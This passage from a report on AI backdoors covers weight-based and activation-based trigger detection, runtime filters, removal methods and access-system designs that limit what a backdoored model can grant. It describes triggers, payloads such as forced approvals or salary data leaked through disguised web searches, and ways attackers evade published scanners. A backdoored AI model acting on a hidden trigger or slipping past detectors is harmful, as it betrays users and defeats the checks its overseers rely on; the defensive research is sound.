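None of this helps a company that buys a finished model, because the supplier rarely hands over the training data.

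### Reading the trigger from the weights

In November 2026, Khilar showed that a defender can sometimes recover part of a trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The defender also needs the weights of its base model and about five ordinary fine-tuned versions of that base, but doesn't need poisoned examples or a prior reason to suspect a backdoor.

The method relies on the fact that a model trained to watch for a particular token has to change how its early layers process that token. Khilar subtracts a clean model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Write Δ*W* for the difference in one part of the network and *x*ₖ for the base model's internal representation of token *k* at that point. The raw score is the size of their product:

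*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖

This score is almost useless alone, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the mean *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) of its scores across pairs of clean models:

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

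The method returns the word or word fragment with the highest *z* in the early layers. For a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger", it returned "ledger". An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

The method's top result was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two kinds of model, and Khilar had fixed the formula before designing those triggers. However, an attacker who knows the formula can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty for high scores to the poisoned training, the method failed on both triggers tested, at every penalty strength. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and clean accuracy did not change. Planting the backdoor in later layers and filling the earlier ones with random changes of a normal size also evaded the method.

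The models had at most 0.5 billion parameters, and the method may not work as well on larger ones. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score for ranking backdoored models above clean ones fell from a perfect 1.0 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing scores 0.5).

The need for a trusted base model is also a serious restriction. If an attacker poisoned the web text used to train the base model, both the base and every version fine-tuned from it would contain the backdoor. The subtraction would then cancel most of the evidence.

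### Microsoft's scanner

Backdoors also leave traces in a model's internal activity, especially in its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on other tokens. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some parts of backdoored BERT models concentrate heavily on the trigger. Their attention looks normal on clean inputs, so an inspector would need the trigger to see the evidence.

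Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, got around this by making the model reveal possible triggers. Their scanner, published in February 2026, has four steps.

1. **Extract memorized text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model writes what a user might have written, and a backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
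2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of the top candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. Tokens in the ordinary prompt pay little attention to the trigger, because the model processes it almost separately. The output also becomes much less random, since the model is now nearly certain what to write. Finally, the answer the model would normally have given becomes improbable. For a candidate *x*, the scanner calculates

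*L*(*x*) = average over the prompts of [*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*]

where *A* is based on the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, *H* is mainly the randomness (entropy) of the output, and *D* reflects how probable the normal answer remains. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. The numbers *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each sign.

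In the last step, the scanner tests the model with 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor with a fixed payload. For models suspected of writing insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

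The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (87.8%) and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five fixed-payload misses, it gave its best scores to pieces of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the fragments it kept. One of the insecure-code detections came from a candidate that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still made the model's code much less secure.

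These rates come from a narrow test. All 41 models with a fixed payload had the same trigger and the same hateful sentence as output, and half of the examples in the poisoned training set contained both. Models are likely to memorize text repeated this often, so an attacker who used less poison might leave less for the scanner to extract. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. Even if the true false alarm rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce none about one time in 18.

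*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a different kind of backdoor, which responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that triggers defined by meaning are harder to extract than fixed phrases, though the experiment didn't test the whole scanner. In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from internal activity when they already knew the payload. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

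The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs the model's files, so a customer who only rents access to the model can't use it. The scanner works best on fixed payloads, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

The test might need to be modified for an access model. The model's normal output is already a nearly certain "allow" or "deny", so a drop in randomness would probably be a weaker sign of a backdoor than it is for a chatbot. The company would also have to replace the general knowledge questions with access requests that the model should refuse.

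### Naming the trigger in a face recognition model

For image models, defenders can calculate a trigger directly. For each label, Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every image. If one label requires a much smaller change than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. This became a standard method for image classifiers. Language models, however, have far too many possible outputs to check this way, and text can't be changed in the tiny, gradual steps that the calculation uses.

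The result is also usually a patch of coloured pixels, so a guard can't tell from it what to look for. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) added a second step in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. They collected pictures of 50 hats, masks, bow ties, fake moustaches and pairs of sunglasses. For each object, their program finds the size and position that best match the calculated patch, pastes the object onto ordinary photographs at that size and position, and counts how often the model gives the target's name. It then ranks the objects by how often they succeed.

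They tried this on 50 backdoored models, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The method's top five guesses included an object of the right type and colour 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that pasted every object at many sizes and positions. The gap widened when they added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, to 68% for their method and 38% for brute force. When the trigger was two objects worn together, the rates were 20% for their method and 0% for brute force.

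An object can be useful to a defender even if it isn't the one the attacker chose. In 92% of the single-object tests, the method found something that activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time. But the search covers only what is in the collection, so it could miss a trigger such as a face tattoo.

These results assume that the defender already suspects the model. Results were much worse for deciding whether a model had a backdoor at all. In a test with 10 clean and 10 poisoned models, Raj and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.94 and a false alarm rate of 0.5. A single test of 10 poisoned models can't produce a rate of 0.94. They attribute the false alarms to accidental weaknesses in the clean models. A company might want to know about such weaknesses, but they don't show that anyone tampered with the model.

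### Watching inputs and outputs during use

A defender who can't inspect the model can still monitor its inputs and outputs. ONION, an input filter, uses a separate language model to find words that make a sentence much less predictable, then deletes them before the main model reads the sentence. In Kim and Lee's tests on Llama 2 7B, where the payload was a rude reply, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 83.5% to 29.4%. The success rate of a grammatical trigger fell only from 96.3% to 86.6%, because the sentence had no single odd word to delete.

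ConfGuard, by Wang and colleagues, detects backdoors by monitoring the model's output. A backdoored model that has memorized a fixed payload assigns unusually high probability to every token in it, whereas a normal answer contains points where several words would do. ConfGuard stops the output when more than 10 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 99%. It needs only the probability of each chosen token, which many model APIs provide, and adds almost no delay.

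Wang and colleagues report that ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered outputs in most tests, with few false alarms. A simpler method in the same tests, which flagged outputs with unusual perplexity, caught 99.16% of the rare-word attacks on one set of questions but also flagged 97.49% of the clean outputs, so a high detection rate alone does not show that a method is useful.

In the main tests, the payload was a command long enough for ConfGuard's count to reach its limit of 10. ConfGuard wouldn't detect a backdoored access model that returned only "allow", because the answer would end long before then. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, since an access model without a backdoor often answers with just as much confidence.

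### Removing a backdoor

Once a company detects a backdoor, the safest repair is to go back to a trusted copy of the model or train a new one on vetted data, but the company may have neither the copy nor the data. Fine-Pruning, introduced in 2018, was an early attempt to repair the existing model. It deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, assuming that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. If the backdoor shares neurons with normal tasks, pruning can damage the model without removing the backdoor.

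Once a defender has recovered part of a trigger, filtering it out of the input may work better than editing the weights. Khilar tried both on six backdoors that initially succeeded every time. Editing the weights to make the model ignore the recovered token lowered the average attack success rate to 10%, and deleting the token from incoming text lowered it to 5%. The filter didn't affect accuracy on clean inputs. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate a backdoor, so blocking one word may leave others that work.

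The part of a model that recognizes a trigger may also be separate from the part that produces the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified inputs with the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Similarly, when Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

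#### Clean fine-tuning and dummy backdoors

If a backdoor's trigger is unknown, defenders usually fine-tune the model on clean data, but many backdoors survive this. In June 2026, Iwahana and colleagues proposed planting a second, dummy backdoor with a trigger the defender chooses, then training the model to behave properly when that trigger is present. Because backdoors with the same payload work in similar ways inside a model, removing the dummy may disable the unknown one too.

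They tested this on the backdoors described earlier, which made models comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse when the attacker's trigger was present. Clean fine-tuning here means training on examples of refusals, and pruning sets half the weights in the model's adapter to zero.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning | Dummy backdoor |
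|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 74.75% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 91.92% | 7.07% |
| Question form | 77.78% | 24.24% | 70.71% | 2.02% |

The dummy trigger was a made-up word, and the method worked even when the attacker's trigger took a very different form. It had little effect on Llama's general usefulness, but Mistral 7B's usefulness score fell by about 10% to 13% when the defender treated a finished model.

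The main drawback is that the defender has to know what the backdoor does. A dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

This method could suit an access model, because the payload its owner worries about is obvious. The owner could plant a dummy phrase that makes the model return "allow", then train the model to apply the real rules when the phrase appears, though nobody seems to have tried this.

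Kim and Lee use a related method that doesn't require knowing the payload. While training a model on data that may contain poison, the defender adds four triggers, each paired with a string of random words. A second round of training teaches the model to ignore these triggers. In their main tests, this reduced the attack success rate to 3.7% or less, but the method is sensitive to its settings. With six defensive triggers instead of four, a small Qwen model responded to the attacker's triggers between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time.

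#### Why the same remedy gives different results

The large differences in the table may depend on how often something like the trigger appears in the clean examples. Many ordinary requests begin with "how" or "why", as the question-form trigger does, so examples of refusals would often teach the model to refuse despite that trigger. They would rarely do so for the Shakespearean trigger, because few ordinary requests sound like Shakespeare.

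Kim and Lee's results fit this explanation. They fine-tuned a backdoored Llama 2 7B on 128 clean examples. The success rate fell only from 96.3% to 94.5% for a trigger that put a subordinate clause first, but from 83.5% to 1.8% for a trigger based on the style in which GPT-4o rewrites requests, which is close to ordinary clear English.

The payload also affects how easily a backdoor can be removed. When the backdoor made the model refuse to answer instead of being rude, the same GPT-4o style still worked 50.5% of the time after clean fine-tuning. Studies also differ in the amount of poison, the model and the number of clean examples, so the removal rate for one attack does not reliably predict the rate for another. Clean recordings nearly removed the voice backdoor described earlier from one speech model but not from another.

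Someone who has tried to remove an unknown backdoor also can't easily check the result. Researchers can measure the attack success rate because they planted the trigger. A company that doesn't know the trigger would see only that the model still works normally, which was also true before the repair.

### Scanning ten thousand models

Suppose a website offers 10,000 models for download and 10 of them have backdoors. A scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These numbers are invented, but the scanner would be a good one. It would give roughly these results:

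| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged models, about one in twelve, have backdoors. False alarms outnumber real detections because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. If 1,000 of the models had backdoors, the same scanner would flag 990, 900 of them correctly.

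The website shouldn't delete all 109 models or accuse the people who uploaded them. It could run a second scanner with the same error rates, which would leave about nine models, eight of them backdoored, if the two scanners' mistakes are unrelated. They may not be, since both scanners could flag a clean model that has memorized an odd phrase. A scanner that reports a possible trigger is more useful, because a person can try the phrase and see what the model does. Even a working trigger may be the owner's own secret key.

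The work involved depends heavily on the false alarm rate. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models can't rule out a rate of 20%, which would give the website about 2,000 false alarms to investigate.

### What a clean scan establishes

In the example, a model that passes the scan has about a 0.01% chance of having a backdoor, down from 0.1% before it. This improvement depends on the 90% detection rate, which applies only to backdoors like those used to measure it. If an attacker uses a kind the scanner can't detect, a clean result barely changes the probability.

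Attackers can also study a published scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove one of the weaknesses their method exploits. Khilar also cites mathematical results showing that attackers who construct the weights of certain networks can hide backdoors that no efficient test will find. These results may not apply to backdoors learned from poisoned data, because training must be able to find the backdoor, so a defender may be able to find it too.

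A clean result covers only the scanned file as it was at the time, not a tampered chat template or a corrupted enrolment record. It may not cover later versions of the model either. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes an image-model backdoor that stays inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task. Neural Cleanse passed all six poisoned models as clean. A company that scans a download and then adapts it should scan the adapted model as well.

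## Access checks that do not depend on the model

A clean scan can't rule out a backdoor, so a safer access system never relies on the model alone to grant entry. The office could keep its face recognition and also require a badge. The stranger in the trigger glasses would then need the chief executive's badge, which no change to the face model's weights could provide.

### Separating identity, rules and judgment

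Suppose a company's access system asks three questions. Has an outside login service confirmed who is making the request? Do the fixed rules allow that person to do this? Does the model consider the request reasonable? Write *A*, *R* and *M* for the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The system grants the request only if

*A* × *R* × *M* = 1

A backdoor can force the model's value *M* to 1, but the result is then *A* × *R*, which the trigger doesn't affect. The intruder still has to satisfy the login service and the rules.

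This protection disappears if the model can influence the other two answers. Abbas and Xu, whose experiment led three models to accept a false developer identity, propose storing a user's role in a record that also states who issued it, how strong the evidence was and when it expires. The model may read the record, but its output cannot create a role or raise the recorded strength of the evidence. A conversation summary that describes someone as a verified developer would therefore not change that person's permissions.

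The rules also have to apply to the action the system is about to carry out. If the model reports that it is opening the staff handbook but calls a tool that opens the payroll folder, a rule that checks only the report will allow the call.

### Tools limited to the user's rights

The file assistant described earlier could open the payroll folder for a warehouse contractor if it used one account with broad access for everybody. The company can prevent this without changing the model. When the contractor logs in, the login service issues a signed token that names him, limits what the assistant may do for him and expires after a set time. The harness attaches the token to each tool call and keeps it out of the text that the model reads and writes. The file server checks the signature and looks up the contractor's permissions, so it refuses a request for the payroll folder even if the trigger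 caused the model to make it.

OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, already supports limited permissions of this kind, as Abbas and Xu point out. But NIST warns that an OAuth access token may remain valid long after the user has left, and forbids services to treat it as a sign of the user's presence without other signals. A model with a backdoor that activates overnight could use the token of an employee who has gone home. For a bank transfer or a password change, the service can ask for fresh proof that the user is present, such as a touch on a security key, and show the details of the request on a screen that the model can't alter.

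### One account recovery request

Account recovery is harder to protect because a user who has lost her phone can't use it to prove who she is. NIST describes recovery as the weak point of many authentication systems, partly because organizations choose cheap backup methods.

Suppose an intruder poses as a customer and contacts a bank's support assistant. He writes that he has lost his phone and has a new email address, and he includes a phrase that triggers a backdoor in the assistant's model. The table shows what happens to his request under two designs. The model's output counts as a decision if the bank acts on it without another check, and as evidence if something else can overrule it.

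| Step | Weak design | Model's output | Strong design | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request | Model labels it as account recovery | Evidence | Model labels it as account recovery | Evidence |
| Establish identity | Model reads the conversation and accepts him as the customer | Decision | Recovery service asks for a code that the customer saved when she opened the account | Not used |
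| Choose where to send a second code | Model enters the new email address | Decision | Recovery service uses a phone number already on file | Not used |
| Look for fraud | Model reports no concerns, so the bank skips its other checks | Decision | Model reports no concerns, but the other checks continue | Evidence |
| Reset the password | Software accepts the emailed code | Not used | Software requires both codes and notifies the customer at her addresses on file | Not used |

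In the weak design, the emailed code is not an independent check, because it proves only that the intruder controls the address he supplied. Shrivastava reports in *Meta fixes Instagram AI support flaw that let hackers take over accounts* that the Instagram attackers benefited from the same mistake. In the strong design, the intruder needs both the saved code and access to the customer's phone number, and the trigger provides neither.

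The model produces the same fraud report in both designs. In the strong design, a suspicious report can add a delay or a phone call, but a reassuring report can never remove a check. The bank still benefits when the model works properly, and a backdoor can only take away that benefit.

NIST's rules for recovering accounts with two-factor login resemble the strong design. The user must supply two recovery codes obtained in different ways, supply one code and another working login factor, or repeat the original identity check. A saved code can be used only once. A code sent by text message expires within 10 minutes, and one sent by email expires within 24 hours.

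Repeating the identity check could bring a backdoored model back into the process. NIST allows a service that kept a face image from enrolment to repeat only the step that matches the person to that image. If a backdoored face model performs that match, an attacker who presents the trigger could gain access to the account without any code.

### What NIST requires of biometric checks

NIST published the current version of its guidelines, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has since turned the requirements into criteria that assessors can check, as Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports. The guidelines don't cover entry to buildings, but the office could borrow their main rule. NIST allows a biometric check at login only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a security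 key, and users must always have an alternative that doesn't use biometrics.

The error limits for login differ from those for identity proofing, the process that first establishes who a new user is. The second column comes from NIST's volume on authentication and the third from its volume on identity proofing.

| Measure | Login | Identity proofing |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
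| Honest users wrongly rejected | Under 5%, recommended | At most 1%, required |
| Fakes accepted by the anti-spoofing check | Under 7%, recommended | Under 7%, required for remote checks |

The figures for identity proofing apply when the system compares one person with one claimed identity. At login, NIST also requires anti-spoofing checks for face recognition and bans voice comparison. A bank that followed the login rules would therefore have no voice check for a universal voice trigger to defeat.

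A system with a backdoor could still meet all these limits, since NIST measures the false match rate at login with impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. The rate therefore doesn't account for active impersonation, which NIST gives as a reason not to rely on biometrics alone. NIST's limits on repeated failures don't help much either, because a face check with suitable anti-spoofing may allow ten failures in a row before it imposes a delay, and an attacker whose trigger works 90% of the time will rarely need a second attempt.

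NIST's guidelines require organizations to disclose where an identity system uses AI and to tell those who rely on the system about the models' training methods, training data, update frequency and test results. A buyer could learn from this that a supplier had collected photographs from public websites, which would be a reason to ask more questions. But a supplier can describe its data honestly without knowing that somebody poisoned it. The AI requirements don't mention backdoors or poisoning, and NIST's list of threats to authenticators includes theft, phishing and dishonest insiders but not tampered recognition models.

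Identity proofing services must also assess the risks of the outside services they use and must have independent bodies test their recognition algorithms periodically. Those tests measure performance, so a backdoored model could pass them. The requirement for a physical authenticator is probably the best protection in the guidelines against a backdoor, though NIST didn't introduce it for that purpose.

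### How much a second check helps

Suppose a trigger passes the first check 90% of the time, and a second check wrongly admits an intruder 1% of the time. If the two checks fail independently, the intruder passes both in

0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009

or 0.9% of attempts. These numbers are invented. The calculation depends on the second check failing no more often when the trigger is present than when it is absent. More generally, the second factor in the multiplication should be the chance that an intruder who has passed the first check also passes the second.

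| Second check | Chance that it also admits him | Chance of entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 90% |
| Independent | 1% | 0.9% |
| Responds to the same trigger in a tenth of cases | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Same model, same trigger | Up to 100% | Up to 90% |

In the third row, the second check always fails in a tenth of cases and fails at its usual 1% rate in the rest. This small overlap makes entry about eleven times as likely as it would be if the checks were fully independent.

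Asking the same model to confirm its answer may achieve nothing. A second model from another supplier is better, but both may carry the backdoor if the company fine-tuned them on the same poisoned photographs. A badge or security key relies on different evidence, so the trigger in the photograph can't affect it. The badge reader must still check that the badge belongs to the person the face model identified. Otherwise, an intruder could get in by wearing the glasses that trigger the backdoor and using his own visitor's badge.

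How much a limit on attempts helps depends on why the second check fails 1% of the time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, an intruder would get in about 60% of the time with 100 attempts, but only about 5% of the time with five. If the check fails because thieves have stolen 1% of employees' badges, repeated attempts on one employee's account won't help him. He would do better to try other employees, so the company should also watch for one person attempting many identities.

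### The cost to honest users

A second check also rejects people who should get in. Suppose the face check wrongly rejects 5% of honest attempts, the most that NIST recommends at login, and the second check rejects 2% because people forget their badges. If these failures are unrelated, about 6.9% of honest attempts will fail. Looking into the camera again won't help someone who forgot her badge, so reception needs another way to identify her.

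Recovery can be worse, because a customer who has lost her phone, changed her email address and mislaid her saved code looks much like the intruder in the table. The bank may have to post a code to her home or ask her to visit a branch, when an AI assistant could have restored her access in minutes. NIST lets a posted code stay valid for up to 21 days within the contiguous United States, which suggests roughly how long she might wait.

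Some users will give up on getting access, and NIST requires organizations to consider this when they adjust their security controls. It recommends tracking failed logins, recovery attempts and the time support staff take to resolve problems. It also requires human staff who can overrule how an automated system handles a complaint. This helps an honest customer who can't get in, but an intruder whom the model has wrongly accepted won't complain. The staff also need a reliable way to identify callers, or intruders will find it easier to get in through the complaints desk than through the login page.

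Fixed rules also work poorly for decisions like the phone permissions discussed earlier because, as Groschupp and colleagues argue, nobody can list every relevant factor in advance. Some people would let an app read their contacts during setup to find friends, and others would object. A model may not suit everyone either, since its decisions matched those of some participants only 27% of the time.

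A company can use fixed rules to limit what the model can approve and let the model decide within those limits. For example, a phone might let the model approve one-time access to the user's location but require the user's own approval for access to contacts. A backdoored model could then expose the user's location but not their contacts. Tighter limits reduce what an attacker can do with a trigger, but they also mean the user has to approve requests more often.

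### Advice and read access

A human reviewer who rubber-stamps the model's advice removes very little of the risk. If a trigger makes the model recommend approval 90% of the time, and the reviewer accepts 95% of those recommendations without looking further, the intruder succeeds at least 85.5% of the time.

The reviewer is more useful if she sees the account name, the requested action and the relevant rule directly from the systems that hold them before she reads the model's recommendation. A summary written by the model could leave out a fact that would have made her refuse. NIST requires training and yearly assessment for staff who compare faces with identity documents. When staff collect a face image in person, they must also look for unexpected materials on the face. This check might expose coloured stickers, but probably not ordinary reading glasses.

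Separate permission checks also do not stop a backdoored model from leaking data that its user is entitled to see. The payroll clerk is allowed to read the payroll folder and the assistant needs it to do its job, so the file server correctly lets the assistant open the files. If the assistant has a backdoor, it could then send the salaries to an attacker disguised as a web search, as the backdoored carers' assistants did with personal details.

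The company can reduce this risk by giving the assistant only the records it needs for the current task and letting it send data only to approved destinations. It could also block web access whenever the assistant has private files open, although the clerk would then have to look up tax rules separately. Even an assistant with no outside connection could give her a false total or leave an employee out of a report. Access controls can't catch such errors, so she would have to check the result against the original files.
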